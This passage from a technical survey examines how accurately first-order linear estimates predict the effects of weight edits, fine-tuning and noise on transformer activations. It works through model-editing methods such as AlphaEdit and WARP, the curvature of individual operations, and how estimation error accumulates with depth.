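These results derive a weight change from a known activation shift, rather than predicting the shift from a weight change. Finding δ requires first running the model with the prompt in place. The weight change also depends on the token, so Goldwaser and colleagues recompute it for every token the model generates. Dherin and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting one fixed change to as many as 100 tokens in a single-layer transformer. Predictions for new tokens improved as they used more tokens for the fit, but a fixed change is generally still an approximation.

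### Changes that leave an input untouched

If ΔW·a = 0, the edited matrix produces the same output on a as before. Later operations then receive the same inputs, so no later activation changes. This holds for nonlinear networks and for ΔW of any size. In a transformer, the condition has to hold at every token position. The result also holds for edits in several layers if each edit has no effect on the original input to its matrix, because each edit then leaves the input to the next edited matrix unchanged.

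In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use this condition to change chosen facts while protecting others. They collect the down-projection's inputs for the protected facts as the columns of a matrix K₀, then construct a projection P that removes the directions these inputs span, so that P·K₀ = 0. An edit of the form ΔW·P leaves the down-projection's outputs for these inputs unchanged, because ΔW·P·K₀ = 0.

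One can combine this with the formula for a chosen shift:

ΔW = d·(P·a)ᵀ/‖P·a‖²

This edit shifts the output by d on a and by zero on every protected input. To protect (0, 3) in the small example, P removes the second coordinate, so P·a = (1, 0). The formula then returns the original edit, which raised the entry 2 to 2.5. The closer a lies to the protected directions, the smaller P·a becomes and the larger the edit must be. If P·a is zero, no edit can satisfy both requirements. AlphaEdit itself solves a least-squares problem that also limits the size of the change and protects the facts edited earlier.

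The protection is only approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues follow earlier work in estimating K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. The down-projection of Llama 3 8B takes an input of 14,336 numbers, so 100,000 samples can easily leave no direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore keeps the directions that the samples use very little, which are those whose eigenvalue in K₀·K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01.

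The guarantee covers facts outside the sample only if their inputs lie in the same protected directions. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, a benchmark that inserts false facts, the score for leaving neighbouring facts alone fell from 89.5 to 67.9. With MEMIT, an editing method without the projection, it fell to 51.6. Suresh and Hariharan measured a similar score for AlphaEdit, 69.0, and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000.

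### Repair with a linearised constraint

*WARP* sets a looser condition for the texts it protects. Their scores may change as long as the label the model already gives each text scores at least 0.3 higher than any other label. For each text under repair, the correct label must score at least 1 higher than any other. Replacing the true score differences with first-order estimates turns these requirements into linear inequalities in ΔW, with a penalty for any repair that falls short.

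Only a nonlinear function σ and the classifier C follow the edited matrix W, so the exact scores also have a closed form. With bias terms omitted, the new scores are C·σ((W + ΔW)·a). Of the two models in the experiments, DistilBERT uses a ReLU for σ, so its estimates are exact until a unit's input crosses zero. BERT uses tanh, which is curved, so its estimates are generally only approximate.

The algorithm checks the repaired texts on the changed network, so if it stops before its iteration limit, every one of them has a lead of at least 1. For the protected texts, the theorem holds only to first order. On a sentiment task, 798 of 800 protected texts in DistilBERT and 786 of 800 in BERT had the required lead after the repair. The others fell slightly short but kept the right label.

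*WARP* also gives each repaired text a radius within which the input to the edited layer can move without changing the label. The radius does not directly show which changes in wording are safe, because a change in wording passes through all the earlier layers first. *WARP* gives no guarantee for texts outside the repaired and protected sets. DistilBERT's accuracy on other reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4% after the repair, and to 0.8% when the repair used no protected texts.

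### Rebuilding an output and predicting a change

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs a set of matrices that reproduces a language model's output almost perfectly, which can look like an exact formula for the whole network. The method relies on writing the operations of many transformers as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. A(x) contains the division by the vector's length in normalisation, the attention proportions in attention, and the gate values in a gated MLP.

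Golden runs the model on a text, freezes all these factors at the values they take, and computes the Jacobian of the frozen network. This detached Jacobian has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's initial vector and adding the products gives the output vector from which the model predicts the next token. The relative error was around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. In a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, it was below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian, applied to the same vectors, did not reproduce the output.

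Freezing part of a function can reproduce its output exactly without correctly predicting how that output changes. For example, write x² as x·x and freeze one factor at 3. The frozen function, 3·x, gives the correct output of 9 at x = 3. When x rises to 3.1, the true output rises by 0.61, but the frozen function rises by only 0.3. The ordinary derivative at x = 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 0.6, close to the true change. However, multiplying that derivative by x gives 18 instead of the correct output of 9.

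The derivative of A(x)·x is A(x) plus a term for how A(x) changes with x. The detached Jacobian leaves out the second term. In a ReLU network without biases, that term is zero unless a unit crosses zero, so the detached and full Jacobians agree. With normalisation they differ. In the earlier example, lengthening h = (3, 4) by (0.3, 0.4) left the normalised vector unchanged, but freezing the divisor at 5 gives a predicted shift of (0.06, 0.08).

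If a matrix reproduces a network's output for one input, that is weak evidence of anything else about the network. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, regardless of how the network responds to other inputs. The detached Jacobian contains more information because it is computed from the network's weights. But Golden notes that it is accurate only at the exact input where it was computed, and expects it to be very different even a short distance away.

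*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of freezing a normaliser. It sets four selected activations to zero at the input of each full-attention layer, then compares ordinary normalisation with a version that keeps the divisor from before the deletion. Freezing the divisor raised the mean score on four tasks from 4.5% to 15.2% in a model with 340 million weights, but lowered it from 28.9% to 22.3% in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Freezing the divisor can therefore make a change look less or more damaging than it is.

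### Networks of infinite width

Some networks become linear functions of their weights as their layers grow infinitely wide, which makes the first-order estimate of their output exact in the limit. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler identified this linearity in 2018, and Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that such networks train as their linear approximations would. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), explain it through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If Δw lists the changes to all the weights, the error in the first-order estimate is at most ½·‖H‖·‖Δw‖², where ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector at any point on the straight line between the old and new weights. The paper shows that ‖H‖ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the network's width.

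A network with one hidden layer shows where this comes from. Let

f = (1/√m)·Σᵢ vᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x)

where the input x is a single number, σ is smooth, and the output weights vᵢ stay fixed at a size of about 1. The derivative with respect to each wᵢ is about 1/√m, so the m derivatives together form a gradient of length about 1. The second derivatives are also about 1/√m. Each wᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the Hessian has entries only on its diagonal, and ‖H‖ is the largest of them. For a weight change of fixed length, going from 10,000 to a million hidden neurons reduces the bound on the remainder tenfold.

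Widening a network does not always make its output linear in the weights. If the network squares its output, the Hessian of f² contains the term 2·g·gᵀ, where f is the output before squaring and g is its gradient with respect to the weights. This term does not shrink as the network gets wider. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* also concludes that some infinitely wide networks stay nonlinear.

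The limit also excludes networks that learn features, which are networks whose hidden activations change substantially during training. Spreading a weight change of length R evenly over m neurons changes each wᵢ by only R/√m, so each hidden activation hardly changes. Shifting every hidden activation by about 1 takes a weight change of length about √m. At that length, the bound on the remainder is about as large as the first-order term can be, so the argument for linearity fails. The limit is also of little use for predicting shifts inside a network, because individual hidden activations stop shifting in it.

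When an edit changes only one neuron's weights, the relative error of the first-order estimate does not depend on the width m. Changing one wᵢ by R changes f by vᵢ·[σ((wᵢ + R)·x) − σ(wᵢ·x)]/√m, so the first-order term and the remainder both contain the factor 1/√m.

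## Which operations break the estimate, and at what size of change

In a network of ordinary width, the remainder of the first-order estimate does not vanish. Its size depends on which nonlinear operations the shift passes through, what input each one received before the edit, and how much the edit changes that input. An edit in one place is the easiest case to analyse because no other weight change interacts with it.

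### The second-order term

Suppose we apply only a fraction t of an edit, so that the edited matrix's output shifts by t·u, where u = ΔW·a. A later activation is then a function of t alone, φ(t) = F(z + t·u), and its Taylor series begins

φ(t) = φ(0) + t·φ′(0) + ½·t²·φ″(0) + …

The term t·φ′(0) is the first-order estimate, since φ′(0) = J·u. The vector φ″(0) measures the curvature of the response along the edit. Its i-th entry is uᵀ·Hᵢ·u, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th later activation with respect to the entries of z.

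When the third-order and higher terms are small, the remainder as a fraction of the shift is about t·‖φ″(0)‖/(2·‖φ′(0)‖). This fraction is proportional to t, so halving an edit roughly halves the estimate's relative error. If we tolerate a remainder of 10%, the linear range ends near t = 0.2·‖φ′(0)‖/‖φ″(0)‖. In the chain of weights with a squared output, raising w₁ by t shifts the output by 9t + 2.25t², so φ′(0) is 9, φ″(0) is 4.5 and the range ends near t = 0.4. At that point the remainder is 0.36 out of a shift of 3.96, or 9%.

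When two operations follow one another, B after A, and each takes and returns a single number, the chain rule gives

φ″(0) = B″·(A′·u)² + B′·A″·u²

The first term is the curvature of B applied to the shift that reaches B. The second is the curvature of A multiplied by the slope of B. Each operation therefore contributes its own curvature, so we can examine the operations one at a time and then consider how their contributions build up with depth.

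Guaranteed limits on the remainder, like the Hessian bound for wide networks, can be far too cautious because they use the largest curvature along the whole edit instead of the curvature at its start. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use a second-order expansion of a small transformer's loss under random weight noise to guarantee its accuracy on unseen inputs. In one example, the guarantee becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if they measure how much the noise changes the curvature, but at about two billion if they bound that change by a formula.

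### Four operations, four examples

The table gives one example of each main kind of nonlinear operation in a transformer. The last column gives the change at which the remainder reaches 10% of the true shift. For normalisation, the shifts are vector lengths.

| Operation | Start | Change | Estimated shift | True shift | 10% remainder at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | input 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
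| Softmax over two positions | score difference 4 | −4 | −0.07 | −0.48 | about −0.2 |
| Product of two factors | 1 and 1 | +0.2 each | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.22 each |
| Normalisation to unit length | length 1 | 1, perpendicular | 1 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

A ReLU unit with an input of 0.1 has a slope of 1, so if the input changes by −0.3, the estimate predicts that the output will fall by 0.3. The output actually falls by only 0.1, to zero. The second-order term doesn't reveal this error, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the corner. The estimate can also be too small. If an input of −0.1 changes by +0.3, the estimate predicts no change in the output, which actually rises by 0.2.

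The average output of a layer of ReLU units changes more smoothly than the output of one unit, because only some of the units cross zero. If the units' inputs follow a standard normal distribution and an edit lowers every input by 0.1, about 4% of the units switch off, and the error in the estimated average shift is also about 4%. If the edit lowers the inputs by 0.5, the error is 24%. The layer's average output therefore follows a curve, even though each unit's output is made of two straight lines. Many newer models use activation functions without a corner at zero. Llama 3 uses SiLU, the function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which bends gradually around zero. Moving a SiLU unit's input from 0.1 to −0.2 lowers its output by 0.143, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.165.

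In the softmax example, a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is 4 higher than the second's. The first position receives 98.2% of the attention, where the slope p(1−p) is only 0.018. If an edit removes the score difference, say by making the query perpendicular to the difference between the two keys, the estimate predicts that the first position loses 4 · 0.018, or 0.07, of the attention. Its proportion actually falls to one half, a loss of 0.48. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss only to 0.21, because the edit moves the head from the flat part of the softmax curve to the steep part, which the derivatives at the starting point describe poorly. If the edit instead raises the difference by another 4, the estimate puts the first position's proportion at 1.05, which is impossible.

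The estimate's accuracy depends strongly on the starting score difference. When attention splits evenly between two positions, the second derivative is zero and the remainder reaches 10% only once the score difference has changed by about 1.1. At a starting difference of 4, a drop of about 0.2 is enough. A head that concentrates on one token responds weakly to small edits, but the estimate of that response has a larger relative error than when attention is evenly split.

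Products are the mildest of the four cases. In a gated MLP, the gate and the up-projection take the same input, so an edit in an earlier layer usually changes both factors. If both rise from 1 to 1.2, their product rises by 0.44. The first-order estimate is 0.4, the sum of the two separate effects, and it omits the product of the changes, 0.04. For a plain product, the second-order term is exactly this missing amount. The relative error can still be large if the separate effects cancel. If one factor rises from 1 to 1.2 and the other falls from 1 to 0.8, the estimate is zero and the true change is −0.04. Attention contains two more such products, query times key and attention proportion times value.

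Suppose the stream h = (1, 0) shifts by (0, 1) before normalisation. The normalised vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), a change of (−0.29, 0.71) with length 0.77. The first-order estimate of this change is (0, 1), which leaves an error of (−0.29, −0.29). The error has length 0.41, or 54% of the length of the true change. Comparing only the lengths of the true and estimated changes, 0.77 and 1, would understate it. The error arises because the estimate follows a straight line while the normalised vector stays on a circle.

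A shift with a component along h adds a second error. If the shift is (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the estimate is still (0, 1), because the derivative of normalisation removes the component along h. But the stream is now (2, 1), and its normalised value moves by only (−0.11, 0.45). The component along h lengthens the stream, which reduces the effect of everything else in it, including the rest of the edit.

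### Why the size of ΔW is a poor guide

The table measures size by the shift that reaches each operation, because two weight changes with the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) can have very different effects. That norm is the usual measure of a weight change, and measuring the weight change directly would be more convenient.

Let the edited matrix have d inputs and m outputs, and let the norm of the change be c. First take a rank-one change aligned with the input, ΔW = c·û·aᵀ/‖a‖, where û is any vector of length 1. It shifts the output by

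‖ΔW·a‖ = c·‖a‖

Now fill ΔW with independent random numbers whose standard deviation is c/√(m·d), which gives it a norm of about c. Each of the m output entries shifts by a random amount with standard deviation c·‖a‖/√(m·d), so the whole output shifts by about

‖ΔW·a‖ ≈ c·‖a‖/√d

A weight change aligned with the input moves the output √d times as far as random noise of the same norm, where d is the input width. For a width of 4,096, the factor is 64. The difference arises because random noise spreads its norm over all 4,096 input directions, while the input at each token lies along only one.

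The gap is even wider for a single number later in the network, such as one logit. Its estimated change is g·ΔW·a, where g holds its derivatives with respect to the matrix's output. Noise has a large effect on this number only if it happens to align with both g and a, so the best change of the same norm has √(m·d) times the typical effect of noise. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that factor is 4,096.

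Fine-tuning is closer to the aligned case than to the random one. The gradient for one matrix at one position is g·aᵀ, so each step of plain gradient descent is a sum of terms that point along inputs the network received. A real update averages over many texts, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, so the update is far from perfectly aligned with any one input. The alignment may still be large enough that a fine-tuned model leaves the linear range at a norm where random noise would have almost no effect. A linear range measured with noise and expressed as a norm therefore can't be applied to fine-tuning. A large norm also doesn't prove that the estimate fails, because an edit with ΔW·a = 0 doesn't change the later activations, however large its entries are.

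For a write matrix, a more useful quantity is ‖ΔW·a‖ divided by the length of the stream that receives the shift. Computing it takes one multiplication by ΔW per token. As a rough guide from the normalisation example, a perpendicular shift of a fifth of the stream's length already produces a 10% remainder at the next normalisation.

### Random noise on every weight

Dufour and colleagues tested the estimate on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by adding independent Gaussian noise to all of its weights. The noise scale is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. They compared predictions on fixed texts, which were prompts for the Countdown puzzle followed by the original model's answers. At every position where the noise changed the highest-scoring token, they checked whether the linearised logits (the original logits plus the estimated shift) changed it to the same new token. The table gives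 the share of these positions where the new tokens matched, over 32 random draws, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Noise scale | Changed top tokens reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% ± 1.9 |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% ± 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 89.7% ± 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 75.9% ± 2.6 |
| 0.004 | 47.2% ± 2.1 |
| 0.006 | 25.3% ± 1.4 |

They used a scale of 0.001 in most of their language experiments, so the linear term accounts for about nine in ten of the changed tokens in that setting. When they replicated Gan and Isola's original version of the noise method, they drew scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The linear account is weaker for the larger two.

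The estimate misses 2.5%, 5.3%, 10.3% and 24.1% of the changes of top token at the first four noise scales, so the share missed roughly doubles when the noise doubles. A second-order remainder would produce this pattern. Suppose only two tokens can be top, the noise shifts the difference between their logits by s, and the estimate falls short of s by r. The estimate then misses a change only if the top token's original lead was between s − r and s. If all small leads are equally common, the estimate misses a share r/s of the changes, and for a second-order remainder r/s is proportional to the noise scale.

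By the same reasoning, an estimate that overshoots still reproduces every real change, but it also predicts changes that don't happen. Dufour and colleagues scored only positions where the noisy model's top token did change, so their metric doesn't count these false alarms.

Comparing top tokens is also a coarse test of a predicted vector. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 9.9, and noise lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. An estimate of −0.1 and +0.1 picks the right new token, even though it captures only a fifth of the shift. An estimate that is accurate to 1% can also pick the wrong token when two candidates are nearly tied. Top-token agreement is even weaker evidence about activations inside the network. The estimate of an inner activation can be badly wrong in directions that hardly affect the logits. It can also be more accurate than the estimate of the logits,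 because the shift has passed through fewer nonlinear operations by then. An agreement of 89.7% is therefore little evidence about the remainder in, for instance, layer 12, where someone might have fitted a monitor.

Experiments on single components give some information about the size of the shift. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Dufour and colleagues added noise to one component of the first layer at a time and measured how much the noisy copies' scores on 200 practice problems varied. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for both the query and the key matrix, 2.6 for the attention output projection and 3.6 for the value matrix. In the 3B model, it was 2.3, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. This variation is a more direct sign of changed behaviour than accuracy after selecting and voting. The results fit the idea that softmax weakens noise in the queries and keys, but noise in the gate matrix, whose effect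 does not pass through that layer's softmax, produced standard deviations almost as low, at 1.8 points in the 1.5B model and 2.4 in the 3B model.

None of these figures measures a remainder. The agreement figures come from adding noise to all the weights at once, so they can't show whether the linearised logits are less accurate for changes to the query and key matrices than for changes to the other matrices. The softmax example suggests they might be, at least in heads that put nearly all their attention on one token. Comparing the exact and linearised logits for changes to each component separately would show whether they are.

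### A step along the gradient

For a given norm of weight change, random noise is the mildest test of the estimate. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) ran a test close to the most severe. For each of 100 fill-in-the-blank factual statements, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then moved those weights a fixed distance η along the gradient. The first-order estimate of the rise in the logit is therefore η times the gradient's length. If the estimate is right, a regression of the actual rise on the predicted rise should have a slope of 1.

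| Step length η | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

R² is the share of the variation between facts that the prediction explains. At a step of 0.01, the logit still rises almost as much as predicted. At 0.1, the slope has fallen to a fifth and the prediction explains little of the variation, so the estimate is no longer useful even for ranking the facts by how much the step changes their logits. The linear range ends somewhere between these two steps.

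Because the gradient step has a known length, we can compare it with the noise in OLMo-3. Noise with a scale of 0.001 on about seven billion weights has a norm of 0.001 · √(7 · 10⁹), or about 84. At that norm the linearised logits still reproduced nine in ten of the changed tokens, while along the gradient the estimate had failed at a norm of 0.1. The two experiments differ in model, edited weights and measure of success, so the size of the ratio between these norms, more than 800, is not meaningful. But we would expect the estimate to tolerate a larger norm for noise than for a gradient step, given the argument about alignment, and the comparison shows that a norm can be a misleading measure of a change's size.

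An edit can have unwanted effects even within the linear range, where the estimate is accurate. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients for factual statements with those for their negations, this time in the last layer and the unembedding. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.85, a small step along the first that raises the answer's score by 1 after "The capital of France is" also raises it by 0.85 after "The capital of France is not". The first-order estimate correctly predicts this side effect, so an editor could use the estimate to reject the edit.

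### Linearised fine-tuning

Real fine-tuning lies between noise and a single gradient step. The usual way to study it is to replace the network by its first-order expansion,

f_lin(x) = f(x) + J(x)·Δθ

where f is the original network's output, Δθ lists the changes to all the trainable weights and J(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to those weights. One then trains Δθ in this linear model. The effect of training on one text on the output for another depends on the products of their gradients, and the table of these products is called the neural tangent kernel. In the linear model the kernel stays fixed throughout training, which makes the outcome much easier to analyse.

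To test the first-order estimate itself, one can insert the weight change from real fine-tuning into f_lin and compare the result with the real model. One can also train both models separately and compare them, but they then end up with different weight changes, so the gap between them combines the remainder with the difference in training.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues made the second comparison in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), using RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They trained low-rank adapters of rank 8, mostly on the query and value matrices, and added a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the original weights. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, λ = 50 kept the weights within a distance of 0.28, and the outputs of the real and linearised models differed by 1.06. Without the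 penalty, the distance was 0.96 and the gap between outputs was 1.47. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, removing the penalty increased the distance from 0.29 to 2.52 and the gap from 1.71 to 2.79.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation. The gap is smaller under the strongest penalty than under none, but it doesn't grow like a second-order remainder. On CoLA the distance rises by a factor of 3.4, so a remainder proportional to its square should become nearly twelve times as large, but the gap grows by only 39%. On SST-2 the gap shrinks from 3.40 to 2.79 when λ falls from 0.1 to 0, although the distance rises. Either the models have left the range where the second-order term dominates, even under the strongest penalty, or much of the gap comes from training the two models separately. The gaps are also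 absolute numbers with no shift to compare them to, so they don't give the remainder's share. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy on CoLA to 74.6%, against 79.4–80.4% for the weaker ones.

Low-rank adapters bring an extra complication, because ΔW is the product of two trained matrices, B and A. In the usual set-up B starts at zero and A at random values A₀, so after training

ΔW = δB·A₀ + δB·δA

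Linearising in B and A keeps only the first term, so the linear model omits part of ΔW even before the network applies any nonlinear operation. The first-order estimate used so far starts from the complete ΔW and doesn't have this error, so it may be more accurate than linearised adapter training suggests.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap. The limit grows with training time and depends on how steep and how curved the network is near its original weights. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy and the AdamW optimiser. Without the penalty, linear behaviour is not guaranteed. They point out that Malladi and colleagues, who applied the tangent kernel to language models in 2023, found linear behaviour in only some fine-tuning tasks, and that a meaningful prompt was important for getting it.

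*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports much smaller errors. It uses the first-order expansion to predict how a model would perform after training on different sets of tasks. For four language models with 7 to 34 billion weights, the error was between 0.07% and 1.8% of the model's whole output. If an output of 10 shifts by 0.2 and the estimate predicts no shift, the error is about 2% by this measure but 100% of the shift. The figures are weak evidence about weight changes because the method also applies the expansion to changes in the prompt's embeddings in its in-context tests, which use the same two tasks.

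Some methods avoid the error by using the linearised model itself as the final model. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists several, including methods for continual learning and for adding together the weight changes from different tasks. The first-order estimate of such a model's output is exact by construction, but running the model requires a Jacobian-vector product for every input.

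The clearest evidence of where the linear model stops matching fine-tuning comes from a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, generated sequences from a grammar with four levels of rules, in which the lowest level determines pairs of neighbouring tokens and the higher levels determine longer stretches. After training the model on the full grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules, starting with those at the lowest level. The linearised model dropped the lowest-level rules at the same time as the real one, but after that the two models' timing differed.

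Luo and colleagues found that the time the real model needed to drop each level's rules grew roughly as the square root of the number of rules kept for each symbol of the grammar, raised to the power of the level. They propose an explanation based on the first training step of a linear model, but consider its assumptions justified only for the lowest level, for two reasons. First, a linear adjustment of existing features can change the probability of a token given its nearest neighbour, but the higher rules depend on combinations of features. Second, once the model has dropped the lowest-level rules, the loss and its gradients have changed, so the direction of the first step no longer describes the later steps. They consider it an open problem why the pattern also holds at the higher levels.

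Luo and colleagues compared the hidden activations for two sequences that differed only in whether they used a kept or a deleted rule. After the deleted rules had disappeared from the output, the activations stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps, so the model still represented the deleted and kept rules as equivalent. This doesn't mean that the activation shift was small, because the activations for both sequences could have moved together.

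The weights, meanwhile, kept moving, but late in fine-tuning their distance from the original weights grew only with the square root of the number of steps. Random updates add up at this rate, whereas a steady gradient makes the distance grow in proportion to the number of steps. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values restricted this late movement but did not affect the early change in behaviour. Most of the change in behaviour therefore happened before most of the distance had accumulated, so the norm of the final weight change is a poor indicator of when, or how far, the outputs shifted.

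## How the shift and its error grow or shrink with depth

As the effect of an edit moves through the network, the activation shift and the remainder can grow or shrink at different rates. In a deep linear network, the shift can grow a thousandfold while the remainder stays at zero. In a transformer, later layers can remove most of the shift but leave an error in the estimate, which is then no longer negligible by comparison. The size of the shift at the output is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the first-order estimate.

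### The remainder from one layer to the next

Let δₖ be the true shift in the stream entering layer k, eₖ the first-order estimate of it, and rₖ = δₖ − eₖ the remainder. As before, Gₖ is the Jacobian of what the layer adds to the stream. The true shift and the estimate follow slightly different rules:

δₖ₊₁ = (I + Gₖ)·δₖ + ½·cₖ(δₖ) + higher-order terms

eₖ₊₁ = (I + Gₖ)·eₖ

Here cₖ(δₖ) is the layer's curvature along the shift, the counterpart of φ″(0) for a single layer. Subtracting the two lines gives

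rₖ₊₁ = (I + Gₖ)·rₖ + ½·cₖ(δₖ) + higher-order terms

Each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by its Jacobian and adds a new error that grows with the square of the shift. After an edit to a write matrix, the remainder starts at zero.

Suppose each layer turns its input h into h + 0.1·h², and an edit raises the first layer's input from 1 to 1.1. The layer's derivative at 1 is 1.2, so the estimated shift in its output is 0.12. The true shift is 0.121, so the remainder is 0.001. In the original network, the second layer's input is 1.1, and its derivative there is 1.22. Multiplying by this derivative increases the old remainder to 0.00122, and the layer's quadratic term adds 0.1 · 0.121² = 0.00146, for a total of 0.00268. The remainder grows from 0.8% of the true shift after the first layer to 1.8% after the second.

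To see what happens over many layers, we can give every layer the same gain g and the same curvature c, and treat the shift as a single number that starts at ε. The estimated shift after L layers is then g^L·ε. Adding up the errors from all the layers, each multiplied by the gains of the layers after it, and dividing by the estimated shift gives

relative remainder ≈ (c·ε/2g)·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

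For g below 1, the sum levels off and the relative remainder approaches c·ε/(2g(1 − g)). At g = 1, the remainder is c·ε·L/2, which grows in proportion to depth. For g above 1, it grows exponentially with depth. The table uses c·ε = 0.002, so a single layer with gain 1 has a relative remainder of 0.1%.

| Layer gain | Shift after 64 layers | Relative remainder, 16 layers | Relative remainder, 64 layers |
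|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001·ε | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | ε | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 1.05 | 23·ε | 2.3% | 41% |

Because the relative remainder is proportional to ε, we can use the same numbers to compare the linear range at different depths. With a gain of 1, an edit 64 layers before the output must be a quarter the size of an edit 16 layers before the output to be predicted equally well. With a gain of 1.05, it must be about 1/18 the size.

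### What a single gain leaves out

The formula is a leading-order approximation because it uses the estimated shift, rather than the true shift, in the curvature term. In the last row of the table, the true shift is much larger than the estimate, so 41% is too low. Exponential growth also can't continue for long in a real network, because attention proportions stay between 0 and 1 and normalisation limits the size of each sublayer's input.

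Constant curvature is also unrealistic. As sublayers add their outputs, the stream usually gets longer, and normalisation divides by its length. If the stream doubles in length and the shift stays the same size, the relative error at the next normalisation roughly halves. The model also assumes that all the new errors have the same sign, so they add directly. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, they could point in unrelated directions. If the gain is 1, the sum of 64 equal errors in unrelated directions would be eight times the size of one error instead of 64 times, and the relative remainder would be 0.8% instead of 6.4%.

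The most serious omission is direction. A layer can shrink the shift but not the remainder, and so raise the relative error, because the two vectors usually point in different directions. Suppose a shift of length 1 has a remainder of 0.02 at right angles to it, and the next layer removes nine tenths of the shift but doesn't affect the perpendicular direction. The shift falls to about 0.1 and the remainder stays at 0.02, so the relative error rises from 2% to about 20% without any new curvature.

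### Adding contributions from many layers

When fine-tuning or quantization changes every layer, the first-order estimate at the output is a sum with one contribution from each changed matrix. If these contributions are the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, the squared length of their sum is

‖Σ vₖ‖² = Σ ‖vₖ‖² + 2·Σ vⱼ·vₖ

where the last sum runs over all pairs. Take 64 contributions of length 0.01. If they are independent, the pair terms average out to zero and the squares add up, giving a total of about 0.08. If they all point the same way, the total is 0.64. If half of them point one way and half the other, the total is zero.

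Even weak alignment matters, because 64 contributions form 2,016 pairs. An average cosine of 0.05 between them doubles the length of the total compared with the independent case, and an average cosine of −1/63, or about −0.016, makes the total zero. Contributions that look unrelated in pairs can therefore largely cancel or reinforce one another as a set.

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, works out the independent case. The method adds Gaussian noise to every weight matrix and to every activation vector entering a matrix multiplication. The noise has a standard deviation of η times the typical size of the entries there. The amplification G is the change in the output per unit of η, when η is very small. To measure that change, Tarawneh uses √(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between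 two probability distributions. Because the noise is independent at each site, the pair terms vanish on average and

G² = Σ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the squared sensitivity of the output to noise at site i. This describes an average over many random draws. It doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning, where the changes in all layers come from the same loss and may be aligned.

If every layer contributes equally, G² grows in proportion to depth. In a residual network that multiplies each layer's output by a factor s before adding it to the stream, the result is

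G² = G₀² + κ·s²·D

where D is the number of layers, κ is a constant for the architecture, and G₀² comes from the parts of the network outside those layers. The derivation assumes that a disturbance of a given relative size has the same relative effect on the output wherever it enters. Setting s = 1/√D cancels the D, so adding layers no longer increases the amplification.

Tarawneh tested this on small image classifiers by measuring the noise floor, the value of η at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. Two kinds of residual MLP were identical at 8 layers, with a noise floor of 0.38. At 64 layers, the floor was 0.20 in the kind that kept s at 1/√8 and 0.41 in the kind that set s to 1/√D. Both have residual connections, so the difference comes from how strongly each layer's output enters the stream.

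Most transformers have no factor of 1/√D, but normalising each sublayer's input has a similar effect. The sublayers' outputs stay roughly constant in size while the residual stream grows, so later sublayers change it proportionally less. By Tarawneh's argument, layer l contributes about 1/l to G², so the sum grows only logarithmically with depth. Going from 12 to 48 layers would multiply the sum by about 1.4 instead of 4.

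In trained networks, amplification often grew less with depth than the growth law predicts. In most of the convolutional networks and vision transformers, it stayed flat or fell slightly, so the assumption that every layer has an equal effect no longer held after training. In GPT-2, G fell from 7.26 in the 12-layer model to 3.39 in the 48-layer one. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so depth alone may not be the cause.

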